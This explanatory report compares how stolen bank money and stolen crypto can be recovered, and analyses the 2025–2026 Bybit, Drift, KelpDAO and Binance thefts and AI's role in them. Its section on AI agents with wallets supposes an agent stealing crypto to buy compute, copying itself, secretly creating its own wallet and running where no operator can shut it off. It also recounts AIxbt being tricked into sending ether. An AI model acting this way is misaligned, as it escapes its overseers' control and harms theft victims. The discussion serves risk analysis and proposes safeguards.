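A blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT noticed the withdrawals on 2 November, two days before the bank announced the attack. He didn't yet know who the victim was. He later said the thieves laundered more than $30 million that the authorities could have frozen if the bank had raised the alarm sooner. If he's right, the bank missed a chance to use the public ledger to recover money that had already left the banking system.

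Most of the protections described above stop working once an exchange releases the crypto to the thief's own wallet. The exchange's identity check may therefore be the last barrier. A delay before new customers can withdraw large sums would give the victim's bank time to discover the theft and contact the exchange.

### Five reasons why crypto is more exposed

Public code is the most familiar explanation, but it makes a theft easier to start and has little to do with whether the victim gets the money back. A thief can study a smart contract and rehearse the attack on a copy, though owners and honest researchers can read the same code. Secrecy doesn't protect banks completely either. Bangladesh Bank's complaint describes malware the hackers had built to work with Swift's own messaging program and delete transaction records, so they had evidently learned a lot about a system that isn't public.

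Stolen crypto is harder to recover mainly because it is controlled by a private key. Marino and Juels (2025) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a government can order a bank to stop a payment or freeze an account. In general, nobody can do this to a bitcoin address without its key.

Keeping most crypto in offline (cold) wallets limits how much a thief can take by stealing the keys to online (hot) wallets. If an exchange holds $2 billion and keeps 5% of it in hot wallets, a thief who steals all the hot-wallet keys gets at most $100 million. To get the rest, the thief would have to deceive the people who approve transfers from the cold wallets.

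Police can also benefit from the fact that anyone with the keys to stolen coins can move them. In August 2016, a hacker took about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. American investigators found the keys in his online storage account in 2022 and seized about 94,000 of the coins, more than three-quarters, without needing any bank's cooperation. Bangladesh has recovered only about a third of the $101 million stolen from its central bank's account in February 2016. But the investigators could seize the bitcoins only because the hacker had stored the keys carelessly.

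Stolen crypto is harder to recover because there may be no institution at the receiving end that can send the money back, not because crypto payments become final sooner. A new Bitcoin block takes about ten minutes on average, so several confirmations can take an hour. The Fed's transfers in the Bangladesh Bank theft were often final as soon as it sent them.

In rare cases, a network's users agree to undo a theft. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's community agreed to change the ledger to reverse the theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. They had time to organise this because the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Some users rejected the change and kept using the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. It's hard to imagine the users of a much larger network agreeing to do this for an ordinary theft.

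Public tracing is a more realistic remedy. Anyone can follow stolen bitcoin or ether from address to address, whereas an outsider couldn't have followed the money through RCBC's accounts. Tracing doesn't return the money by itself, but it helps if the thief sends the coins to an exchange that knows who he is and is willing to freeze them. Marino and Juels note that thieves can avoid this by choosing exchanges with poor identity checks or using *mixers*, services that combine many people's coins to hide where each came from.

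Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen tokens before they reach an exchange, but they have to act before the thief swaps them for an asset the issuer doesn't control. If a thief has $100 million in stablecoins and his software swaps $1 million for ether in each Ethereum block, he needs 100 blocks. Blocks arrive every 12 seconds, so this takes 20 minutes. An issuer that takes two hours to check a victim's request would be too late to freeze any of the thief's tokens. AI could help a thief plan the swaps, but simple software can already carry them out this quickly.

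Because DeFi services are linked, an attack on one can cause losses for people who have never used it. Suppose a thief exploits a flaw in a bridge to create $100 million of unbacked tokens. If a lending service accepts the tokens as collateral and lends up to 70% of their value, the thief could borrow $70 million in sound assets. He won't repay the loan, so the lending service's depositors lose $70 million even though its code worked correctly.

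The lending service can reduce its losses by limiting how much of each kind of collateral it accepts. If it accepts no more than $10 million of the bridge's tokens, it can lose at most $7 million this way. Banks can also lose money when a borrower's collateral turns out to be worthless, but a bank can usually identify the borrower and take them to court.

Security budgets vary widely in crypto. A small service that holds $100 million and earns 0.1% of that in fees each year has an income of $100,000. That may not cover one full-time security specialist, although a successful thief could take the whole $100 million. Large exchanges can spend far more, but thieves still took an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance in the week before Arkéa's announcement.

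Some banks also spend too little on security. According to a Bangladeshi police specialist quoted by Reuters, Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect computers to Swift. On average, it kept more than $1 billion at the New York Fed. The Fed had much more to spend on security, but the hackers didn't need to break into it because they could send it orders from Bangladesh Bank.

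Of the five, control by key matters most after a theft. The others mostly help a thief get in or take more, or give victims less time to respond.

### Whether instant payments close the gap

The $58.2 million that left RCBC's accounts on Tuesday had been there since Friday. With instant payments that worked all weekend, the thieves could have moved it on within minutes. If each transfer takes ten seconds and software forwards the money as soon as it arrives, it can pass through six accounts in a minute. A bank that tried to recall it half an hour later would have to trace it through all six.

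Instant payment systems still limit the size of each payment. At FedNow's maximum of $10 million, moving the $133 million reportedly taken from Arkéa would require at least 14 payments, and the $951 million that hackers tried to take from Bangladesh Bank would require at least 96. A burst of maximum-sized payments ought to trigger an alert, if the bank's software can respond in time.

The thief also needs somewhere to send the money. Suppose banks investigate any new account that receives more than $10,000. A thief moving $100 million without triggering an investigation would need 10,000 accounts. Criminals recruit people to lend them accounts, but recruiting 10,000 people would be slow, and any of those people might talk to the police. With crypto, the thief doesn't need to recruit account holders, because a computer can create 10,000 addresses in seconds.

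Instant payments leave banks much less time to recover stolen money, but a thief still needs an account in somebody's name to receive it. Bank transfers come closest to being as hard to recover as crypto when the receiving account belongs to a crypto exchange. An instant payment to the exchange, followed by an instant withdrawal in crypto, would make the theft irreversible before the bank's staff had opened the first alert.

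### An AI agent with its own wallet

A bank account needs a legal owner, which can be a person or a company. An AI system is neither, but it can create a crypto wallet without anyone's approval.

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI agents access to crypto creates dangers that don't arise with ordinary money. Payment companies already offer products that let agents make purchases, but the money can come from a human customer's bank account, which the bank can close. If an agent holds the key to its own crypto address, no bank can close it, and outsiders may not realise that an AI agent controls the address.

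The agent could use the stolen crypto to rent more computing power, which would help it keep running or copy itself. Researchers who test AI models for this ability have checked whether the models can set up a Bitcoin wallet. An agent that wasn't designed to steal might still do so, because money is useful for almost any goal.

Smart contracts could also help the agent hire people. Marino and Juels point out that a contract can pay a worker automatically once it has confirmed that the job is done, so the worker doesn't have to trust the employer. An agent that couldn't open a bank account could use such a contract to pay someone who has one. But the contract needs a reliable way to check that the job was done, which is harder for a bank transfer than for a transaction on the same blockchain.

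Some AI agents already hold substantial sums. One called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, and its promotion of the coin raised the holding's value to more than $1 million. Another, Lobstar Wilde, mistakenly sent someone $450,000 worth of cryptocurrency instead of $100 worth. An attacker tricked a third, AIxbt, into sending him about $100,000 in ether.

None of these agents stole anything, but the examples show that agents can hold and send real money and can be careless with it. An AI that stole crypto might lose it to another thief, and it too would have no bank to ask for help.

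Marino and Juels accept that exchanges and stablecoin issuers can sometimes intervene. They also discuss the objection that AI agents would only be committing familiar crypto crimes, and reply that agents can operate on a larger scale and may develop unexpected abilities. The objection seems right about the theft itself, since a human thief with a private key has as much control over the coins as an AI agent would. The bigger difference is in how the thief spends them. A human usually wants a house or a car, and the police may catch him when he pays for it. An AI agent might only buy computing power, which some companies will sell for crypto.

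An agent has to run on a computer, so whoever operates that computer may be able to switch the agent off. Some developers, however, are trying to run agents on networks of sealed processors, where no single operator can inspect or control them. Even if someone stops the agent, the victim won't get the coins back unless someone finds the key. If the agent had the only copy, the coins may be lost for good.

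Marino and Juels suggest limiting how much an agent can spend, requiring a human to co-sign its transactions, and designing smart contracts that someone can shut down. These measures would help with agents whose developers have given them a wallet, but they wouldn't stop an agent that secretly created its own. This is one reason they want developers to test models for this ability before release.

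Banks' checks on new customers can fail too. RCBC accepted forged driving licences for people who didn't exist, and if Raymond is right, exchanges accepted false identities in the Arkéa theft. AI can produce convincing documents and copy faces, so an agent might deceive a bank that checks new customers only online. But it would have to repeat the deception for each account, and the bank could close the account as soon as it discovered the fraud.

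### Stopping payments without stealing

Recalls and identity checks don't help against an attacker who doesn't want the money. Such an attacker can cause enormous damage by stopping payments or making a bank's records unreliable. A one-day failure of CHAPS, Britain's high-value payment system, would delay roughly £350 billion in payments. Almost all the money would still exist the next day, but a family waiting for a payment to complete their house purchase might have nowhere to sleep that night.

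Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major incidents at euro-zone banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) study reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). About a fifth of the incidents began at outside suppliers. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports that the ECB had not yet seen a cyber incident that threatened the euro-zone banking system as a whole.

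These figures count incidents without measuring their cost, and one theft like Arkéa's could do more financial damage than many short outages. The data also end just before that attack, which was malicious and resulted from a weakness at a supplier. A low share of malicious incidents in the past is a poor guide to attackers who will have better AI models, though it does suggest that banks already have plenty of accidental failures to fix.

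An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 shows how far an accidental failure can spread. Portfolio explains that it began with a fault in the automated system that tells other computers how to find a database service in northern Virginia. Services that relied on the database also failed, and engineers had to intervene manually. Users in more than 60 countries reported problems. Only a small share of the reports concerned financial services, but an attacker who could cause the same fault on purpose might choose a time or supplier that would hurt banks more.

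Banks that share a supplier can all fail at once, even if each bank is no more likely to fail. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a serious supplier failure. On average, one bank will fail every five years if they use separate suppliers, while all 20 will fail together every hundred years if they share one. The average number of bank failures is the same, but customers can often use another bank when only one fails, and may have no alternative when all 20 do.

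The large suppliers' systems may also be safer than what a bank could build. CNA reports that the ECB thinks these suppliers can make banks more resilient, because they often have privileged access to the most capable AI models and know how to use them. The European Banking Authority, which helps set EU banking rules, is also worried about shared suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026).

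Attacks intended to disrupt are becoming more common. Cyprus Mail reports that Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of Cyprus's central bank, counted about 800 publicly disclosed cyberattacks worldwide in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure. That was twice as many as in 2022. In the euro area the number rose sixfold, to nearly 200. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and the figures cover much more than banks.

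Corrupted records could be worse than an outage. Suppose an intruder quietly changes a few customers' balances every day for 30 days. The bank's nightly backups will copy the wrong balances. Once the bank finds out, it may have to restore the last clean backup and work through every transaction since then. At 2 million transactions a day, that is 60 million transactions, and the bank might have to close accounts or restrict payments in the meantime. Separate transaction logs would make the job easier, unless the intruder had changed those too.

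Blockchains are better protected against this kind of attack, because changing one computer's copy of the ledger achieves nothing. An attacker cannot rewrite old balances for the same reason that a victim cannot reverse a theft. But many owners reach their crypto through an exchange, which keeps its own ledger and may rent computers from the same cloud companies as the banks. The 2025 Amazon outage left many customers of Coinbase, a large American exchange, unable to use their accounts, although the blockchains kept running.

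The ECB's advice includes telling bank customers to keep "sufficient cash" in case an attack affects their bank. A household could buy food with it for a few days, but a company with 500 employees to pay would still have to wait for its bank.

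## What the thefts of 2025 and 2026 show

In four of the largest crypto thefts of 2025 and 2026, the thieves began by deceiving employees or compromising computers, rather than by exploiting a flaw in a smart contract. AI may have helped them, but nobody has published proof that an AI system planned or carried out any of the four thefts by itself.

| Theft | Amount | How the thieves got in | How they gained the power to move funds |
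|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Tampered with a supplier's software | Employees signed a disguised transaction |
| Drift, April 2026 | About $285 million | Befriended staff over several months | Two administrators signed transactions in advance |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | About $292 million | Took over servers that a bridge relied on | The bridge accepted a false message |
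| Binance, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Held a fake job interview | Misused the service that signs withdrawals |

### Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO

The exchange Bybit kept its ether in a cold wallet, and several employees had to sign each transaction. The employees prepared transactions on a website run by another company, Safe, and the thieves tampered with Safe's software instead of attacking Bybit directly, according to Crypto Valley Journal. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* shows that Safe's service stored the details of each proposed transaction along with the sender's signature. All the signers therefore depended on the same supplier.

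On 21 February 2025 the website showed Bybit's signers a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signatures were genuine, and requiring more of them wouldn't have helped much, since every signer saw the same tampered page. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that other companies had frozen only about 4% of the stolen money.

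Drift, a DeFi trading service, says that people posing as a trading firm spent about six months getting to know its staff. They met some of the staff at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to seem genuine. Two of the five people who controlled Drift's settings then signed transactions without understanding what they would do. The thieves held these transactions until 1 April, when they used them to take over the settings, made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, and borrowed real assets against it. Two signatures were enough, and Drift had no waiting period in which the other three could object.

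KelpDAO issues a token that represents ether its customers have pledged to the Ethereum network. On 18 April its bridge released about $292 million of these tokens in response to a message about a deposit that was never made. LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's messaging system, said attackers had taken over some of the servers its verifier used to check the other blockchain and had knocked others offline. KelpDAO's bridge needed approval from only one verifier, so no other verifier could block the false message. The thieves then used many of the tokens as collateral to borrow ether from Aave, which left Aave with bad debts although its own code had worked correctly.

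An AI agent could plausibly do much of the technical work in these thefts, such as tampering with a website or taking over a server. It couldn't have met Drift's staff at a conference, but many staff never meet the people they work with, and the thieves who robbed Binance did everything remotely.

### How the thieves got into Binance

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, published its first account of the theft on 3 November 2026, five days after it happened. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes an attack that began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered program while looking for an AI coding tool. The program reached him through an advert, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).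 Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached a different engineer through a real job site. He had separate video interviews with people posing as a recruiter and as the chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) adds that the interviewer won his trust by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos. As part of the application, he downloaded a programming exercise onto his work computer, and it installed malware.

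On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more computers, one belonging to the engineer they had tricked in June and the other to a colleague on the wallet team. On the engineer's computer they found a credential that let them run their own programs on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the credential to reach the service that signs withdrawals.

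Binance called the malware a "zero-day" because its security software hadn't recognised it. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware, and that two employees had simply been persuaded to run malicious programs. His objection is reasonable, because Binance's account doesn't describe a previously unknown flaw in any software. Binance co-founder Changpeng Zhao wrote that a theft this large "means serious security failures occurred".

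The attackers didn't need to succeed often. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026). If those were the only failures, the attackers succeeded once in 58 attempts and took an average of $109 million per attempt.

### What the AI tool did

The victim's internal AI tool is the only AI system known to have played a role in the theft itself. Mynavi News notes that Binance hasn't explained which of the tool's functions the attackers misused. Companies often let such tools search internal documents or run commands on other computers, and either function could help an intruder. Without more detail, it's impossible to tell whether the tool made decisions for the attackers or only connected them to other employees' computers.

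Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the tool the new part of the attack. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he lists the other elements, none of which required a language model: an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and excessive permissions. Segal adds that an employee may be slow to report a suspicious job interview, because reporting it means admitting to job hunting on a work computer.

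The best-documented role of AI in any of the four thefts was as a weak point in the victim's defences. A company that connects an AI tool to many of its computers may give intruders, including human ones, a new way to move between them.

### Why multi-party signing didn't stop the transfers

Binance splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, and it has found no evidence that a private key leaked. The thieves didn't need a key, because they obtained valid signatures by sending their own requests to the signing service from inside the company, bypassing the normal withdrawal process.

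Splitting a key offers little protection if every party accepts instructions from the same service and a thief controls it. People at Bybit trusted a tampered website, and machines at Binance seem to have accepted a request because of where it came from.

The thieves also used an Ethereum feature that lets an account authorize a smart contract to act for it without revealing the private key. They used the signing service to give their own contract partial control of a Binance hot wallet. That permission was still on the blockchain when Binance suspended withdrawals.

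Multi-party signing then slowed the defence. Nobody at Binance held a complete key, so nobody could cancel the permission immediately, and staff had to follow a special procedure. They finished at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the first large transfers. The thieves had taken the money in about twenty minutes, according to Forbes BiH's *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (2026).

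### How much was frozen

Binance says that it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the affected assets. Early reports said "close to $3 billion", but as of 30 October Binance had verified only $2.54 billion. The figure was still $2.85 billion in late November, according to iProUP's *Binance alerta por los hackeos con IA*, so it seems that most assets were either frozen very quickly or not frozen at all.

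The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle accounted for about $2.4 billion of it. The Bybit thieves took ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, and that probably explains most of the difference between 4% and 45%. The Binance thieves could have kept more if they had taken fewer stablecoins or swapped them sooner.

The thieves did try to get rid of some of the stablecoin that Tether could freeze at their address. Crypto Valley Journal reports that they deposited $60 million of it with Aave and borrowed about $44.6 million in a token backed by ether. They could then keep the token without repaying the loan. They would lose about 26% of the money this way, but nobody could freeze the token at their address.

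Binance replaced the stolen assets with its own funds and promised that customers would lose nothing. It could afford to because the loss was only about 4.4% of its reserves, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026). That is the smallest share lost in any exchange theft for which an estimate exists. WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost nearly half of its reserves in an earlier hack. Keeping most assets out of attackers' reach apparently worked at Binance, but its loss was still more than four times Bybit's in value.

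### Who did it

On 31 October the FBI said that North Korea was responsible. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI tied the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for the North Korean hackers it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. The FBI listed 628 blockchain addresses and asked crypto companies to block transactions linked to them. In its announcement, the FBI named no individuals and did not establish how the hackers got in, as IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) points out.

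Two blockchain analytics firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft. Chainalysis's evidence included stolen money that had mixed with the proceeds of a $350 million theft from the exchange Bitget in September. The mixing is good evidence that the same people handled both sums, but weaker evidence of who they were, because the blame for the Bitget theft also rests on private assessments.

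North Korea denies the accusation. Kim Yo-jong, its leader's sister, called it a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). She suggested looking at who would get any recovered crypto, since the US government had announced plans to put confiscated coins into a national reserve. A South Korean official said it was her first statement on a hacking accusation, and that North Korea usually answers through its foreign ministry.

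The method fits North Korea's record, though other criminals could copy it. Help Net Security describes a long campaign in which the country's hackers pose as recruiters. SBS News' *핵미사일보다 치명적인 한 방…AI 달고 8조 원 털어간 북한 해커들* (2026) says the same trick worked in a 2024 theft in Japan.

### Losses by cause

The security firm Blockaid attributes about 74% of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 to operational compromise, such as stolen keys and deceived staff. Flaws in smart contracts caused more incidents but smaller losses.

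The Binance theft increases the imbalance. Forbes BiH reports that TRM Labs counts $8.7 billion stolen in 2026, including the Binance theft, which makes up 73% of the total. Adding Drift and KelpDAO brings the share to about 80%, so thefts that exploited a flaw in a contract account for at most about 20% of the year's losses.

North Korean thieves rely even less on flawed code. Of the 100 incidents TRM has attributed to them since 2022, only 13 involved exploiting code, and those brought in about 1% of the money. The other 87 thefts were each worth about 15 times as much on average. Ari Redbord of TRM says that the people who control the keys are now the industry's biggest vulnerability.

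These figures support the sceptics' point that contract flaws account for a minority of the money stolen, but future losses from them could be larger. Thieves may have preferred to deceive people because valuable flaws were hard to find, and AI could make finding them easier.

Operational compromise is also partly a technical problem. KelpDAO's thieves attacked servers, and Binance's had to find their way through a company's network after one employee made a mistake. AI agents have become very good at that kind of work. Because the category includes both posing as a recruiter and hijacking a server, it doesn't show which of these tasks AI could take over.

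### Why the totals differ

Firms that track crypto thefts often disagree about the amount stolen, even in a single case. For the Binance theft, Chainalysis first estimated at least $5.9 billion and then $6.4 billion, while Arkham, another analytics firm, linked nearly $6 billion to 55 addresses. Binance gave a figure of $6.3 billion, which it described as an estimate of the assets affected rather than a confirmed amount stolen.

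One reason is that the firms counting thefts include different crimes. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) covers only stolen assets that Beosin can trace on a blockchain. It leaves out small phishing losses and insider thefts that companies haven't disclosed, so it says true losses are higher. A firm that also counted thefts from individual wallets would report far more incidents, but perhaps not much more money stolen.

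Theft totals also depend on whether they include money that the thieves did not keep. Attackers took about $610 million from Poly Network, a bridge, in 2021 and returned almost all of it. In 2022, thieves took a nominal $570 million from BNB Chain, a blockchain linked to Binance, but Zhao estimated that only about $100 million had left the blockchain. Subtracting frozen assets would reduce the Binance theft from $6.34 billion to about $3.5 billion.

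The Binance loss is the largest on record only if each theft is valued at the prices of its day. The exchange Mt. Gox lost around 850,000 bitcoins between 2011 and 2014, worth $450 million to $500 million at the time. At $59,300 each, the price before the encryption scare of December 2026, they would be worth about $50 billion, eight times the Binance loss.

TRM and Chainalysis also disagree about North Korea's share of the money stolen in 2026. TRM puts it at about 85% and Chainalysis at 89%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Four percentage points of $8.7 billion is about $350 million, so a disagreement about one theft the size of Bitget's would be enough to explain the difference.

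### The evidence that thieves used AI

TRM Labs infers from the growing sophistication of North Korean hackers' attacks that they are using AI. EconoTimes reports that researchers who spoke to Bloomberg made a similar inference from TraderTraitor's recent techniques and suggested that AI may be helping the group choose which companies to rob. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that experts believe the hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

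A sophisticated theft is weak evidence of AI use when the suspects could already carry out such thefts without it. In March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, thieves took almost $620 million from Ronin, the blockchain behind a popular game. The US Treasury blamed Lazarus, a North Korean group, and the attack reportedly began with a fake job offer to an engineer. Suppose that 80% of the group's thefts would look as polished as the Binance one if it used AI, and 60% would if it didn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the group used AI should then raise that estimate to only 57% after seeing such a polished theft.

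The Binance theft may not have been very sophisticated. Binance described it as a combination of advanced techniques, but Segal's list is mostly familiar tricks and poor security. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, has since warned that AI makes fake recruiters and companies much harder to recognise. He may be right, but Binance has just lost $6.3 billion and so has a reason to present the attack as hard to stop.

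Other researchers cite the number of incidents. TRM counted 325 in 2026, compared with about 150 in all of 2025. CertiK's count of thefts that exploit old code, mentioned earlier, also rose. AI could have caused the increase by making it worthwhile to search many small contracts. But the number could also have risen because there were more services to rob, analysts got better at finding small thefts, or successful attacks were easy to copy against similar programs. TRM may also have changed what it counts.

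These two arguments are about different thieves. If AI makes an elite team better at deception, there may be a few more huge thefts, whereas if it lets less skilled people exploit obscure contracts, there should be many more small ones. The rise in incidents is some evidence that less skilled people are using AI this way, but it doesn't show how thieves robbed Binance.

The security firm Cyvers has pointed out that little forensic proof of AI use is public. Such proof might include an AI company's records of a conversation with the thief, or an AI agent's logs on a seized computer. Victims can publish the malware they find, but AI-written code can look much like code a person wrote with care.

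Microsoft's research is the most specific public evidence about the group accused of robbing Binance. SBS News reports that Microsoft studied eight North Korean hacking groups and found that three, including TraderTraitor, used AI in much of their work. They use it to write deceptive documents, create malware and extend their access on a victim's computer. North Korean hackers have also used AI to make fake profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft owns both sites, so it is well placed to spot these profiles.

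If the FBI has blamed the right group, this makes it likely that the thieves used AI somewhere in the Binance attack, but they may not have needed it. A hacker who used AI to polish a recruiter's message might have fooled the same engineer with one he wrote himself.

### Qureshi's argument after October

In July 2026 Haseeb Qureshi argued that the fears about DeFi were a false alarm, partly because thieves were stealing less per month than before. The Binance theft ended that trend for crypto as a whole. The amount stolen in that one evening was more than twice what TRM recorded for all of 2025.

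| TRM Labs' count | 2025 | 2026, including Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | $2.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Number of thefts | About 150 | 325 |
| Largest theft | Bybit, $1.5 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion |
| Largest theft as a share of the total | 52% | 73% |
| Everything else | $1.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Average of everything else | $9.4 million | $7.3 million |

Excluding the largest theft of each year (Bybit in 2025), thieves took $2.4 billion in 2026, up from about $1.4 billion in 2025, even though the 2026 count doesn't cover the full year. The thefts from Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget make up about $930 million of the 2026 figure. Without them, it would be about $1.4 billion, the same as in 2025.

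Qureshi could fairly reply that he was talking about DeFi, whereas Binance is a custodian and its thieves didn't exploit a flaw in a smart contract. His other observation, that the median theft was shrinking, also still holds after October, because one very large theft barely changes the median of 325. But the table supports the more worrying explanation for the shrinking median, which is that AI has made small targets worth attacking. The number of thefts more than doubled, while the average size, excluding the largest, fell by about a fifth. Better detection of small thefts would produce the same pattern, though.

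A deeper problem with his argument was that huge thefts are too rare for a few months without one to mean much. If thefts of more than $1 billion happen once every two years on average, the chance of having none in a given six months is about 78%. If AI doubled their frequency, the chance would still be 61%. Six months without one is therefore only slight evidence against a doubling of the risk.

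The Binance theft in October isn't strong evidence that AI played a role either. The same team could have carried out one theft of this kind in 2025 and another in 2026 by using the same methods on a larger target. Anyone who rejected Qureshi's conclusion because his sample was small can't consistently treat the Binance theft as proof of the opposite.

### AI-assisted thieves and autonomous ones

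According to Microsoft, AI assists North Korean attackers, but people still choose the targets and make the final decisions, even where AI does much of the work in between. An autonomous system would have to decide for itself what to do after each step. For example, it would have to notice in June that the engineer's colleagues were worth pursuing, then return in September with a fake job for someone else.

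No step of the Binance theft looks clearly beyond the best AI agents of late 2026. They can hold convincing written conversations, and software can imitate a face and voice on a video call. Agents can also search a computer for credentials and use them to reach other machines. The hardest part for an agent might have been staying unnoticed. The attackers controlled at least one of Binance's computers for weeks, and AI agents have been much worse at evasion than at breaking in.

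An agent would find it much harder to combine these steps over five months than to complete the tests in the ranges described earlier, which last hours or days. It would have to keep a false identity consistent, wait for a stranger to answer, and recover after Binance replaced the first computer. It could make up for some of its failures by approaching hundreds of employees at once. Zhao believes that the real attackers targeted hundreds of employees and systems and compromised only a few.

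The speed of the final transfers does little to distinguish the two kinds of attacker. The transfers were automated and took billions of dollars in about twenty minutes, but an ordinary script can send prepared transactions that quickly. Better evidence of an AI agent would be a change of plan within seconds of a transfer failing or Binance suspending withdrawals. Binance hasn't published the logs that might contain such evidence.

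Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign of 2025 in detail because the attackers used its model, Claude, and it had records of what Claude did. Thieves who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such records with an AI company. A theft could therefore be fully autonomous without anyone but the thieves knowing.

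## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Banks and crypto firms can use AI to look for flaws in their own software before thieves find them, but AI speeds up this search much more than it speeds up writing, testing and installing fixes. A thief can use a flaw as soon as he has a working exploit, whereas a bank stays exposed until every affected machine has the fix.

### From discovery to the last machine

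Microsoft's MDASH system uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to look for software flaws and check whether they are real. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026) reports that by May it had helped find 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Microsoft also planted 21 flaws in a private program that no AI model could have seen in training. MDASH found all of them, with no false alarms.

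Confirming a flaw has become cheap too. According to ADSLZone's *Microsoft ya usa la inteligencia artificial para proteger Windows* (2026), Microsoft spent an average of $3.61 on AI for each test that demonstrated a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet.

Fixing flaws takes longer. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026), Microsoft describes sending 59 reports of AI-found flaws to the volunteers and engineers who maintain the core of Linux. Eight of Microsoft's exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. By 11 November, the maintainers had accepted 38 fixes. If each fix dealt with one report, 21 reports still had no accepted fix.

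Microsoft uses AI to draft fixes for Windows, but *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (Endicott, 2026) reports that AI isn't replacing people. Someone who knows the program still has to judge whether the fix works and what else it might break, and few people can do this for a given program. In May, Anthropic said that some maintainers of open-source software had asked it to report flaws more slowly, according to Xataka's *Tenemos que prepararnos para los próximos meses*.

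| Step | What AI speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Most of the work | Very little |
| Confirming it | Building a test that triggers the flaw | Judging how serious it is |
| Writing the fix | The first draft | Review by someone who knows the program |
| Testing it at the bank | Writing and running tests | Trying it with connected systems and realistic traffic |
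| Installing it | Deciding which updates are most urgent | Waiting for a time when systems can restart |
| Reaching the last machine | Finding forgotten computers | Replacing those too old to run the new version |

Banks test updates because a bad one can stop payments. In November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's email and office service, Microsoft 365, affected about 80% of customers. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains that the fault came from a July update but appeared only when the system was busier than in Microsoft's tests. A few days later an internal network at the NSA failed. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the failure to urgent fixes for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

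Whether a bank should test a security update before installing it depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of stopping the bank's payments for a day, at a cost of €20 million, and five days of testing reduce that chance to 0.1%. Testing therefore saves an average of €180,000. Suppose also that an attacker who used the flaw would steal €100 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.01% a day, waiting five days costs an average of €50,000, so the bank should test first. If AI raises the chance to 0.1% a day, waiting costs an average of €500,000, so the bank should install the update untested and risk the outage. AI therefore makes outages more likely even if no attack succeeds, because it gives banks more reason to skip testing.

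A bank that updates 99% of its 20,000 computers still has 200 that an intruder could use. Some of those may be machines that nobody remembers. Others may have downloaded the update but not be running it yet. The Chrome browser, for example, has to restart before an update takes effect.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

An attacker can learn about a flaw from a published fix by comparing the old and new versions of the program. For example, if the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, the old one probably mishandles long messages. This comparison used to take a specialist days or weeks for a complicated program, but AI can read both versions quickly.

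Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, thinks AI is better at this than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026), he uses this difference to explain why attackers were already exploiting only one of the roughly 1,090 flaws that Microsoft fixed that month. He warns that there may be just as many attacks as before, with more of them aimed at flaws that already have a fix.

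AI can speed up both attackers and defenders and still leave a bank less safe. Suppose criminals need 14 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, and a bank needs 10 days to install the fix. The bank is protected four days before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the bank's to five, the bank is exposed for four days.

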